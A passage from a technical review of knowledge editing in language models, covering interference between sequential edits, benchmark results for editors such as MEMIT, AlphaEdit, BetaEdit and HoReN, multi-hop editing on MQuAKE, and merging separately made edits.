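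At $c = 0.5$ that is $0.75\,v_1 + 0.5\,v_2$, so the first fact has lost a quarter of its own value and gained half of the second fact's. If the tester reverses the order, the second fact is distorted instead.

One such mixture might still produce the right answer, but small overlaps add up. Suppose 100 later keys are at right angles to each other and each overlaps the first key by only 0.05. By the same steps, the first key keeps $1 - 100 \times 0.05^2 = 0.75$ of its value and picks up 0.05 of each later value. If the later values have length 1 and are also at right angles to each other, the unwanted part has length 0.5, the same as after a single edit with an overlap of 0.5.

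Solving for both edits together avoids the damage. As long as $c$ is below 1, the store

$$W = \frac{(v_1 - c\,v_2)\,k_1^T + (v_2 - c\,v_1)\,k_2^T}{1 - c^2}$$

returns $v_1$ for $k_1$ and $v_2$ for $k_2$ exactly. An editor can reach the same store in sequence if it remembers the first key. It then closes the second gap with $(k_2 - c\,k_1)^T/(1 - c^2)$ in place of $k_2^T$. This direction is at right angles to $k_1$, so the first fact stays as it was. The price is a larger change to the weights, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1.

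### A thousand edits to QAEdit questions

For their main sequential test, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one at a time, using questions that all three of their models had originally got wrong. They then tested the final model with their realistic protocol. Each cell gives edit success, then locality.

| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 0.531, 0.072 | 0.454, 0.204 | 0.229, 0.004 |
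| MEND | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | not run |
| ROME | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001, 0.028 | 0.001, 0.000 |
| MEMIT | 0.002, 0.000 | 0.002, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| GRACE | 0.015, 1.000 | 0.018, 1.000 | 0.022, 1.000 |
| WISE | 0.195, 0.184 | 0.060, 0.003 | 0.072, 0.104 |

Yang and colleagues report an average success of 9.3% across all editors except FT-M, but their table gives that figure only when FT-M is included. Without it, the average is 2.8%. FT-M reaches 40.5%, but its locality averages only 9%, so it also changed nearly everything else. GRACE similarly raises the overall locality to 21.3%, while the other five editors average about 4%.

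GRACE's perfect locality score and 2% success rate suggest that it did almost nothing. Its scores under the usual protocol, with teacher forcing, support this. On Llama-3-8b, it matched 36.8% of the target tokens for edited questions and 35.8% for rewordings, compared with 99.9% and 36.6% in the single-edit tests. Since GRACE edits rarely carry over to rewordings, the model seems to have answered the edited questions about as well as it would have without any edits. The same pattern appears on ZsRE and CounterFact.

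ROME failed differently, with a teacher-forced score of 3.4% on Llama-3-8b, far below the roughly 36% that an inactive editor gets. If the edits had only faded, the score would have returned to about that level. A score near zero means that the model could no longer predict even the easy tokens, so the edits had damaged the model as well as each other. Under the realistic protocol both editors score close to zero, so only the teacher-forced score distinguishes the almost untouched model from the broken one.

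MEND fails because its network learned to adjust the gradients of the original model, and after a few edits the weights no longer match that model. Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of zero on Llama-3-8b after only 100 MEND edits, whatever the batch size.

### Larger batches help one editor and hurt another

If solving for edits together avoids interference, larger batches should help. Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8b with batches of up to 80 edits for FT-M, 16 for MEND and 1,000 for MEMIT, the most an 80-gigabyte graphics card could hold. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits at once, and its success fell sharply as the batches shrank, as expected from the two-key example. FT-M did best with one edit at a time and much worse with larger batches.

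They suggest that FT-M does poorly because it minimises the average loss over a batch, which can leave individual edits unfinished. MEMIT computes a separate value for each edit before combining them. But neither editor reached a 30% success rate after 1,000 edits at any batch size, whereas MEMIT reached 65% in single-edit tests on this model. Batching removes the damage from ignoring earlier edits, but a thousand facts and the model's existing knowledge still have to be stored in the same weights.

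### Sequential editors that remember

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, sort sequential editors by how they treat earlier edits. In simplified form, each update is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + g_t\,k_t^{T} A_t^{-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the gap the edit should close, and $A_t$ sums $kk^T$ over the new key and all the keys that the update should disturb as little as possible. A history-agnostic editor protects only a sample of general knowledge, as MEMIT does when someone simply runs it again and again. A history-regularised editor, such as AlphaEdit, also protects the keys of earlier edits.

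Their own rule, which they call batch-equivalent, protects the earlier keys and also corrects the gap. If $r_t$ is the gap measured on the original weights $W_0$, the rule uses

$$g_t = r_t - (W_{t-1} - W_0)\,k_t$$

The subtracted term is what earlier edits already contribute at the new key. In the two-key example with $c = 0.5$, if an editor protects $k_1$ but uses the uncorrected gap, the first fact stays intact but the second key returns $v_2 + 0.5\,v_1$ instead of $v_2$. With the correction, both facts are exact. An editor that fixes its target in advance and measures the gap on its current weights makes the same correction automatically, so which of the last two groups an editor belongs to depends partly on how it computes its gap.

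Liu and colleagues then derive limits on how large the weights can become. In the worst case, the size grows in proportion to the number of edits for history-agnostic editors and with the logarithm of that number for history-regularised ones, while for their own rule it stays below a constant. They use a store of a single number as an example to show that the limits are tight. If every key is 1, the protected knowledge has weight 1 and the gap is always 1, then 1,000 edits increase the stored number by 500 with a history-agnostic editor, about 6.5 with a history-regularised one and about 1 with their own rule.

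The gap in this example never closes, however many edits are made. Real gaps would usually shrink as the store approached its target, so the limits describe a worst case rather than typical growth. The limits also assume that keys and gaps stay bounded, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse. In their measurements, the three kinds of editor do follow the predicted order. Even with the batch-equivalent rule, though, the size of one edited layer in Qwen3-8B rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000.

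The equivalence is exact in theory, but computers round numbers, and the errors accumulate over thousands of updates. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of running their rule against making the same edits in one batch. The table shows edit success on Qwen3-8B after 10,000 edits.

| Method | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| One batch | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Sequential, recomputing the weights from the original each time | 91.3 | 90.9 |
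| Sequential, updating the weights step by step | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Sequential, updating the weights and the inverse of $A_t$ step by step | 81.2 | 83.9 |

The last version is the fastest, taking nine hours for 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. But the paper's main results for Qwen3-8B match the first sequential version, so its best accuracy and best speed come from different programs. The equivalence also holds only when the edits change a single layer, or several layers that each have an independent goal. In MEMIT, changes in early layers normally affect what later layers have to do.

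Some editors instead shrink each update after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. Liu and colleagues tested four such methods on AlphaEdit without its memory of earlier edits, and they delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

### Whether the protected keys matter

A memory of past keys does more than make every update smaller. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested this by replacing the keys of past edits with keys from randomly chosen other edits, which also shrinks the updates but protects the wrong facts. It also tested doubling MEMIT's usual preservation weight. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, both changes slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but lowered edit success.

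They also tested AlphaEdit's guarantee for existing knowledge by measuring how far the outputs for the sampled keys moved, which they call knowledge leakage. Leakage would stay at zero if the guarantee held exactly, but it grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. Each edit slightly changes these outputs through the weakly used directions that AlphaEdit treats as unused.

Their editor, BetaEdit, adds a penalty for this leakage. It also steers new updates away from directions that past edits use, and recalculates those directions every 1,000 edits. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing either part reduced success after 5,000 CounterFact edits from 89.0% to zero.

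### Edits that share a subject

The overlap between keys is largest when two edits concern the same subject. ROME and MEMIT compute the key at the last token of the subject's name, so an edit to Grete Stern's husband and another to her birthplace have nearly the same key. With $c = 1$, the two-key formula gives $W_2 k_1 = v_2$, so the second edit completely replaces the first value. Solving for both edits together doesn't help, because the matrix can't map one key to two different values. The best compromise is the average of the two values, which may produce neither answer.

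Such edits are still possible in principle. A value is a long list of numbers that later layers use differently depending on the question, so one value could hold both the husband and the birthplace. The editor would have to group requests by subject and search for a value that gives all the answers. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025), by Dong, Shen and Xia, addresses this conflict in batches of edits that share a subject.

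CounterFact and ZsRE hide the problem, since each edit typically has its own subject. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the *BetaEdit* paper, and show what happens when keys overlap for another reason. They compared edits at the subject's last token with edits at the last token of the whole prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". These are the success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact:

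| Place of the edit | Past edits protected | After 300 edits | After 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | No | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| Last token of the prompt | Yes | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| Last token of the subject | No | 79.7 | 0.0 |
| Last token of the subject | Yes | 96.8 | 95.6 |

Protecting past edits works well only when their keys differ enough. A score of 95.6% after 2,000 edits to separate subjects is therefore weak evidence of how an editor would perform on 2,000 edits to a few hundred people, with several facts about each. To test that case, a researcher could make between one and five edits per person and report success separately for each number of edits.

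### Scores after 5,000 edits or more

Several papers from 2026 report success after 10,000 edits or more, but they use easier scoring than the Mirage study, which reports failures at 1,000.

| Study | Sequence | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 edits, one at a time | After an instruction, a free answer that ends by itself and satisfies a judge |
| Liu and colleagues, *BetaEdit* | Up to 10,000 edits, one at a time | The target is the model's most probable output |
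| Liu and colleagues, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* | 10,000 edits, one at a time | The target is the model's most probable output |
| Fang and colleagues, *HoReN* | Up to 50,000 edits | Share of matching tokens in a free answer cut at the target's length |

The ZsRE scores in the *BetaEdit* paper look like token matches under teacher forcing, although the definition in the second and third rows sounds strict. Before any edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 37% on both the edited and the unrelated questions. That is close to its token-match score on unrelated ZsRE questions in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, where its exact-match score was almost zero. A ZsRE score of 90% is therefore an improvement from a baseline of about 37%. On CounterFact, the unedited model scored only 0.3% to 0.4% on the edited questions.

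In the *BetaEdit* comparison, all the locate-then-edit methods protect past edits. The table shows edit success after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 edits.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 → 87.1 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 97.0 → 93.2 | 97.8 → 74.5 → 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 86.0 → 84.2 → 0.0 | 98.9 → 95.9 → 82.6 |
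| BetaEdit | 96.8 → 89.0 → 73.2 | 98.0 → 97.4 → 96.6 | 98.8 → 96.6 → 86.0 |

After 300 edits, the three editors are within three points of each other on CounterFact, with BetaEdit slightly behind on Llama. A test that stopped there would not have shown which editor would last. The model matters as much as the editor, since AlphaEdit outlasts MEMIT on GPT-J but fails first on Llama. An unedited model would score about 37% on ZsRE, so the zeros there again indicate a broken model and not just forgotten edits.

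BetaEdit's success on CounterFact also came with lower accuracy on neighbouring questions. Over 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 10.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 21.8% without editing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 3.8% correctly, compared with 14.0%. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, which reached 91.3% on Qwen3-8B in the later paper, gave the new answer to only 49.0% of rewordings.

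None of these results at 10,000 edits comes from the realistic protocol, which could matter a lot. In Jung and colleagues' results, AlphaEdit scored more than a third lower in free generation than under teacher forcing after only 743 ZsRE edits.

### Storing each edit separately

Memory-based editors can avoid overwriting because each edit gets its own entry. The difficulty is retrieving the right entry, and retrieving none when a question is unrelated to any edit. HoReN, Fang and colleagues' editor, builds on GRACE's design but compares the directions of internal states and ignores their length.

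For each question, HoReN averages the states of the last few tokens at one layer and scales the average to length 1 to get a vector $q$. It then moves $q$ a tenth of the way towards a weighted average of the stored keys, which gives far more weight to keys similar to $q$. If the cosine similarity between the new $q$ and the closest key exceeds a threshold, HoReN adds that key's stored value to the layer's output. Otherwise, the original model answers.

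Suppose the stored keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a rewording gives $q = (0.8, 0.6)$. Its cosine with the first key is 0.80. The weighting that Fang and colleagues use gives the first key 98% of the weight, and the small move raises the cosine to 0.83. The first key's edit now applies if the threshold is 0.82, which is within the range they use for Llama models.

On Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 ZsRE edits, ignoring length raised the score on rewordings from 0.07 to 0.33, and the small shift raised it to 0.93. Many rewordings must have been just below the threshold for such a small shift to matter this much. The shift has to stay small because repeating it many times would pull every question, even unrelated ones, towards some stored key.

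HoReN kept edit success, generalisation and locality all above 0.89 after 50,000 edits to the same model. After 10,000 edits, the geometric mean of these three scores was 0.67 for UltraEdit, 0.51 for WISE and 0.08 for AlphaEdit. But Fang and colleagues truncated each answer to the target's length, and in the Mirage study, removing that truncation halved ROME's success on bare questions.

Results for the same editor also conflict between papers. The *HoReN* paper reports an edit success of 0.99 for GRACE after 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, whereas Yang and colleagues report a teacher-forced score of 0.264 after the same number of ZsRE edits. The two scoring methods are too similar to explain the gap, so the programs or settings probably differed. After 5,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues report a locality of 0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the *BetaEdit* paper reports no loss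 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a closely related but different model.

HoReN's storage grows by about 4.08 million parameters per 1,000 edits, so 50,000 edits need about 204 million, or 2.5% of an 8-billion-parameter model. WISE's memory has a fixed size, which is smaller than HoReN's storage beyond about 15,000 edits.

### Related facts and repeated updates

Finding the right entry is harder on WikiBigEdit than on ZsRE. WikiBigEdit, which Thede, Roth and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes its edits from Wikidata, and its locality questions share both subjects and related properties with the edited facts. In Fang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B with 500, 1,000 and 3,000 of these edits, HoReN's edit success stayed at about 0.99, but its generalisation was only 0.75 to 0.77 and its locality 0.63 to 0.68. Neither declined much as the number of edits grew. The weakness therefore seems to come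 from how similar the questions are, and a test with more ZsRE-style edits would not reveal it.

A stream of real updates would also change some facts more than once. Suppose one edit changes the answer to "Who is the British prime minister?" to Boris Johnson, and a later edit changes it to Liz Truss. In a weight matrix, the second value replaces the first because their keys are identical, which is what the user wants. When a matching entry has a different answer, HoReN keeps it and adds a second entry. The two entries then have identical keys, and the matching rule does not favor the newer one. Fang and colleagues list conflicts between edits over time as a problem for future work. To test for them, a researcher could edit some questions twice and count only the latest answer as correct.

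## Answering questions that need several edits

A model can store two edits and still fail to use both in one answer. Researchers test this with multi-hop questions, which require the model to go through several facts in turn.

### Two edited facts in one chain

One record in the dataset from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is about the film *WALL-E*. One edit changes the film's creator from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and another moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters from Glasgow to Beijing. The question is in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters.

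- Old chain: WALL-E → Andrew Stanton → Pixar → Emeryville
- New chain: WALL-E → James Watt → University of Glasgow → Beijing

Neither edit says that the University of Glasgow employed James Watt, so the model has to supply that link from what it already knows. A wrong answer often hints at what failed:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Emeryville | The model returned to the old chain |
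| Glasgow | The model used the edit about WALL-E but not the one about the university |
| University of Glasgow | The model stopped one step early |
| Some other city | The model lost the link between James Watt and his employer |

A tester can ask for each of the three facts separately. If the model gets all three right but still answers the full question wrongly, it has the facts but doesn't combine them.

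Recalling every edit is already harder than recalling one. If a model recalls each of four edits 90% of the time, it may recall all four in anywhere from 60% to 90% of cases, depending on how the failures overlap. If the failures are independent, the rate is $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$. Damage to the model could make it miss all four edits on the same questions, which would leave the rate at 90%. If the failures never coincided, each edit would fail on a different tenth of the questions, and the rate would be 60%.

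### How MQuAKE builds and scores its questions

Zhong, Wu and colleagues took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, using 37 relations and well-known subjects. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, and used a GPT-3.5 model to write three versions of a question about each chain. Then they replaced one or more facts in each chain, sometimes all of them, with false ones and followed the chain to its new answer. They also checked that GPT-J could recall the unedited facts in the new chain.

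The MQuAKE experiments use 3,000 of these records, of which 1,073 need one edit, 1,046 need two, 568 need three and 313 need four. More than a third of the questions therefore test the consequences of a single edit, not whether the model can combine several. A separate set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 records based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, each with one edit.

The main score, multi-hop accuracy, counts a record as correct if the model answers any of the three versions correctly. If $Q$ is the set of versions and $a^*$ the new answer, the score for one record is

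$$\mathbb{1}\big[\,f_e(q) = a^* \text{ for at least one } q \in Q\,\big]$$

This scoring is generous, because a model that gets each of the three versions right 5% of the time, independently, scores $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) also reports accuracy per question, which avoids this inflation.

### What weight editors scored

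The table shows GPT-J's results when the researchers edited it for one record at a time. In the last column, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The unedited model is scored on the old answers.

| Editor | Single edits recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Multi-hop accuracy | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
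| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model recalled every fact it needed for 91.3% of the records but answered only 7.0% of them correctly. The unedited model also knew every fact but answered only 40.5% correctly, so most of the edited model's failures to combine facts had nothing to do with editing. The unedited model may also have seen some of the real combinations in training, but it can't have seen a chain created by editing, such as the one from WALL-E to Beijing.

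The recall scores also provide a rough check on whether ROME's edits fail independently. If they did, the model would recall all the edited facts for about 78% of the records. It recalled them all for 84.6%, which suggests that failures tend to fall on the same records. However, the prompts in the whole-chain test included worked examples, which may have raised recall.

ROME's edits take effect at the subject's name, which may explain why written reasoning helped the edited model. The question about WALL-E never mentions the University of Glasgow, but once the model writes that name in its reasoning, the edit can take effect. The unedited model showed no such gain from written reasoning.

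The edited layer also matters. *CaKE* (2025) describes ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as editing early layers, which the model may already have passed when it works out the university internally. IFMET, from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), also edits later layers for this reason. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that making the same ROME edit redundantly in GPT-J raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 points. It tested edits to the first fact in a chain separately from edits to the second, which helps show where an edit stops working.

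Zhong, Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as questions need more edits, but questions with more edits also have longer chains. These are the scores with written reasoning on GPT-J:

| Editor | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits | Chain of 2 facts | Chain of 3 | Chain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.1 | 40.2 | 50.0 | 53.9 | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| MEND | 12.7 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
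| ROME | 23.7 | 26.5 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| MEMIT | 16.7 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

ROME did slightly better with two edits than with one, and on chains of two facts it came within about two points of the unedited model. Its performance collapsed once chains reached three facts, and a question with three edits needs a chain at least that long. To separate the effect of more edits from the effect of longer chains, a tester could use only chains of four facts and vary the number of edits from one to four.

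### Why fetching one edit is not enough

The model needs both edits to reach the answer "Beijing", but some memory-based editors, such as SERAC, choose a single stored edit for each question. If the editor fetches the edit about WALL-E, the model can reach the University of Glasgow, but it will then answer "Glasgow". If it fetches the edit about the university, the model still starts from Andrew Stanton and answers "Emeryville".

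Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, tested EREN, an editor that can fetch several edits for one question. It stores edits as written notes and places the most relevant ones before the question. They took 512 examples from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that combine information from different passages, and stored all the passages as edits to a FLAN-T5 model. Another 512 examples served as unrelated questions.

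Without any notes, the model answered 23.4% of the questions correctly. This rose to 38.9% with one note, 60.9% with several, and 70.7% in the best setting. The extra notes also changed more unrelated answers, and the share that stayed the same fell from 95.7% to 89.1% over the same range.

Part of the gain comes from fetching more notes, which makes it more likely that the most useful one is among them. Some questions may need only that note. Giving the model each necessary note alone, then both together, would separate this effect from the benefit of combining notes.

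EREN also searches only once, using the original question. That works poorly when the question doesn't name the subject of a later edit, as with the University of Glasgow. MeLLo, the editor that Zhong, Wu and colleagues propose, searches at every step. It has the model break the question into smaller ones and answer the first from its own knowledge. It then fetches the closest stored edit and prompts the model to check whether that edit contradicts the answer. If it does, the model replaces its answer with the edited one before going on to the next question.

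The next table shows multi-hop accuracy as the number of records edited together grows. The last row gives the share of records for which MeLLo with GPT-3.5 fetched every edit it needed.

| Editor and model | 1 record | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 11.8 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| MeLLo, GPT-J | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| All needed edits fetched, GPT-3.5 | 88.1 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 |

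MeLLo scored well above MEMIT at every size, but a larger memory made it harder to find the right edits, and it still answered some questions wrong after finding them. Zhong, Wu and colleagues write that MeLLo answered 73.1% of the questions correctly when it had fetched every needed edit, but their own scores rule this out. With 3,000 records, MeLLo fetched every needed edit for 59.7% of the questions and answered 30.9% of all questions correctly. Even if all the correct answers came from questions with every edit fetched, the rate would be 30.9/59.7, or 52%.

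A model can fail by breaking the question down badly. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) addresses cases in which the model skips a relevant edit. For example, if the model's first sub-question is "Which company employed WALL-E's creator?", it may answer "Pixar" without first identifying the creator, and so miss an edit to that fact.

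### Errors in the dataset

For several years, most new editors for multi-hop questions were tested mainly on MQuAKE. A different group, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), found in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* that many of MQuAKE's records were faulty. The most common fault is a clash between records. For instance, one record makes Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States, while another depends on his real citizenship. When a tester stores the edits from all 3,000 records together, edits from other records conflict with 998 of them, so an editor that follows every edit is marked wrong on those records.

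In 672 of the 3,000 records, all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain leads from Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions just ask for Mohler's religion. Editing his employer shouldn't change the answer, but the answer listed as correct in the record does change.

The audit also found clashes in 76% of MQuAKE-T after 100 edits. These clashes arise only when a tester also asks about unedited records. The 2023 experiments did not do this, so the figure does not invalidate their scores.

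Zhong, Wu and colleagues released a corrected set of 3,000 records in September 2024, and the scores above come from the revised version of their paper. The correction removes clashes between edited records, but Zhong, Lu and colleagues report that the incomplete questions and a few duplicates remain. Their own version rewrites the questions and, each time the tester asks one, temporarily removes clashing edits from the memory. This can't work for weight editors, whose edits share one set of weights, so they provide a separate set of 6,334 records for these editors.

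The faults had little effect on weak editors' scores but lowered a strong editor's considerably. With 1,000 records edited on Vicuna-7B, MeLLo scored 14.4% on the original data, 14.1% on the 2024 correction and 14.6% on the remastered version. Zhong, Lu and colleagues' GWalk, which stores edits as a graph of connected facts, scored 36.1%, 41.0% and 57.4% on the same three versions. Their tests also include questions from unedited records, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2023 results.

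### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A model can reach the correct final answer without following the new chain. It might write that James Watt worked for the University of Edinburgh and still end with "Beijing", because the edit has made that word more likely. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain. This metric works only if a program can parse the steps the model writes.

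Several newer editors put the edits in the prompt and train the model to reason from them. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to pick out the relevant edits before applying them. It tested the model on 3,000 MQuAKE records, adding up to two irrelevant facts for each fact the question needs. Accuracy reached 90.2% and fell by 6.3% under heavy distraction.

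That is far above the scores from 2023, but the task is easier in one respect because the prompt already contains the necessary edits. The training questions also came from MQuAKE. They don't overlap with the test questions, but both use the same few relations, so the model may have learned the dataset's patterns as well as a general skill. *Reason-KE++* (2025) adds that a model rewarded only for its final answer can take shortcuts in the steps before it.

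Qwen2.5-7B is an ordinary chat model trained for this task. Models built to write long reasoning may behave differently, as Vision-R1 did when it rejected edits about images in its reasoning. Filtering the test questions also affects comparisons. *ACE* (2025) tests GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-8B, but only on questions where the unedited model reasons correctly. The unedited GPT-J failed most questions in 2023, and this filter removes such failures.

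### Several findings in one medical image

"Composition" has a different meaning in M3Bench, a benchmark for models that answer questions about medical images. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, built it from 1,398 images and 16,276 questions. They edit a model on an image with a single finding, such as a collapsed lung, and then test whether the edit still holds on images that show that finding alongside others. To test whether edits combine, they would need to correct two findings separately and then show the model an image with both.

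Two scores measure composition. Generality is the share of previously wrong answers about the edited finding that become right. Locality is the share of previously right answers about other findings in the image that stay right. The models generate freely, without teacher forcing. The table gives generality and then locality, in percent, after sequential edits. BalancEdit is a memory-based editor similar to GRACE that sets a different radius for each edit.

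| Editor | LLaVA-Med | BioMed-Qwen | HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (gradient-based) | 68, 35 | 51, 23 | 34, 29 | 39, 15 |
| MEND (gradient-based) | 4, 2 | 8, 4 | 6, 11 | 10, 16 |
| BalancEdit (memory-based) | 23, 47 | 25, 14 | 31, 47 | 22, 38 |
| GRACE (memory-based) | 6, 1 | 26, 9 | 23, 9 | 16, 15 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that edits made by gradient-based editors carry over well but damage other answers, while edits made by memory-based editors preserve other answers but carry over poorly. On these two tests, that pattern fits LoRA and BalancEdit better than it fits the two families as a whole. MEND, a gradient-based editor, did badly on both tests, and GRACE, a memory-based editor, broke at least 85% of the right answers about other findings.

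LoRA's side effects were clearer in another test, which asked questions other than the edited one. After a sequence of LoRA edits, only 3% to 11% of previously correct answers remained correct, compared with 55% to 77% for BalancEdit. After a single LoRA edit, 65% to 90% remained correct, so most of this damage came from accumulated edits.

To explain the difference, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' internal states for different images. When they edited HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B on brain and lung cases, LoRA also shifted its states for the heart and abdomen, while BalancEdit left those almost unchanged. But a second abnormality in an image can move its state outside BalancEdit's stored radius, so the edit doesn't apply. In one case, an edit taught the 34-billion-parameter model to recognise a single brain lesion, but it failed on an image of the same patient with one more lesion. A larger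 radius would cover more such cases but also apply the edit to unrelated images, because the states for different conditions lie close together.

The generality scores depend heavily on brain edema, the subject of 660 of the 1,000 edits in that test, so they are weaker evidence of how edits to other findings generalize.

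## Merging separate edits and combining them with other changes

Several people may each edit their own copy of a model and later want all the changes in one model. These edits are made separately, not in sequence, so an editor can't measure the effects of earlier edits and adjust for them. An edited model may also undergo other changes before anyone uses it, such as compression or further training, and its edits have to survive those too.

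### Adding the weight differences

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the starting model and $\theta_k$ its weights after change $k$ alone. To merge $K$ changes, a tester adds up the differences, each with a coefficient $\lambda_k$ that sets its strength:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\tau_k, \qquad \tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$$

The tester then scores every change twice, once in its own model and once in the merged one. If $S_k$ is the score on the questions for change $k$, the retained share is

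$$R_k = \frac{S_k(\theta(\lambda))}{S_k(\theta_k)}$$

Suppose two sets of edits succeed on 90% and 80% of their questions when applied separately, and on 81% and 40% after merging. The first set retains 90% of its original success rate and the second retains 50%. The average of these ratios, 70%, doesn't show that the second set lost half its success. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports this kind of ratio averaged over tasks, alongside the plain accuracy.

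The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) credits task arithmetic to Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022. They fine-tuned copies of a model on different tasks and called each copy's change in weights a task vector. Adding several task vectors to the original model improved it on several tasks at once, and subtracting one weakened the corresponding behaviour.

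In the same year, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022), in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, merged edited image generators. A user drags points on up to ten generated images, for example to give cats long rabbit ears, and the method trains the generator to make the same change in all its images. Adding the weight changes from two edited generators produced rabbit-eared cats with curly ears, and a slider set the coefficient for each edit. Wang and colleagues compared their method with others on single edits and showed the combined edits in pictures.

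The coefficient matters even for a single weight difference. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ZsRE edits, then shrank the weight difference and set its smallest entries to zero. Edit success fell from 99.8% to 97.0% and portability from 47.5% to 39.6%. The F1 score on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, rose from 63.6 to 75.2, compared with 72.6 for the original model. The size of the recovery on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, is unclear because the paper's main results show a rise from 79.0% to 79.4%, but its breakdown of the method shows one from 41.6% to 68.4%. The experiment merged an edited model only with its original model, so it doesn't show whether separate edits combine.

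### From whole tasks to single facts

Good results with task vectors don't guarantee that edited facts will merge well. A task score averages over many examples, so a small disturbance may lower it by only a point or two. The same disturbance can make the model get an edited fact wrong, because the fact has only one right answer.

The two-key store shows what merging does to facts. If two people start from the same empty store and each write one fact, their updates are $v_1k_1^T$ and $v_2k_2^T$. With both coefficients at 1, the merged store returns

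$$v_1 + c\,v_2 \ \text{ for } k_1, \qquad v_2 + c\,v_1 \ \text{ for } k_2$$

where $c$ is the overlap between the keys. With $c = 0.5$, each fact keeps its own value but also picks up half of the other's. In sequential editing, only the first fact would be distorted. Halving both coefficients halves the unwanted part, but it halves the wanted part too.

In *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) took 700 edits from MzsRE, a translated version of ZsRE, in 12 languages. They computed one update per language containing all 700 edits, then merged the 12 updates. The table gives the average of edit success, generalisation, locality and portability over the 12 languages, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The scores are token matches, apparently under teacher forcing.

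| Merging rule | Llama, MEMIT | Llama, AlphaEdit | Qwen, MEMIT | Qwen, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 46.2 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 49.5 |
| TSVM | 55.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
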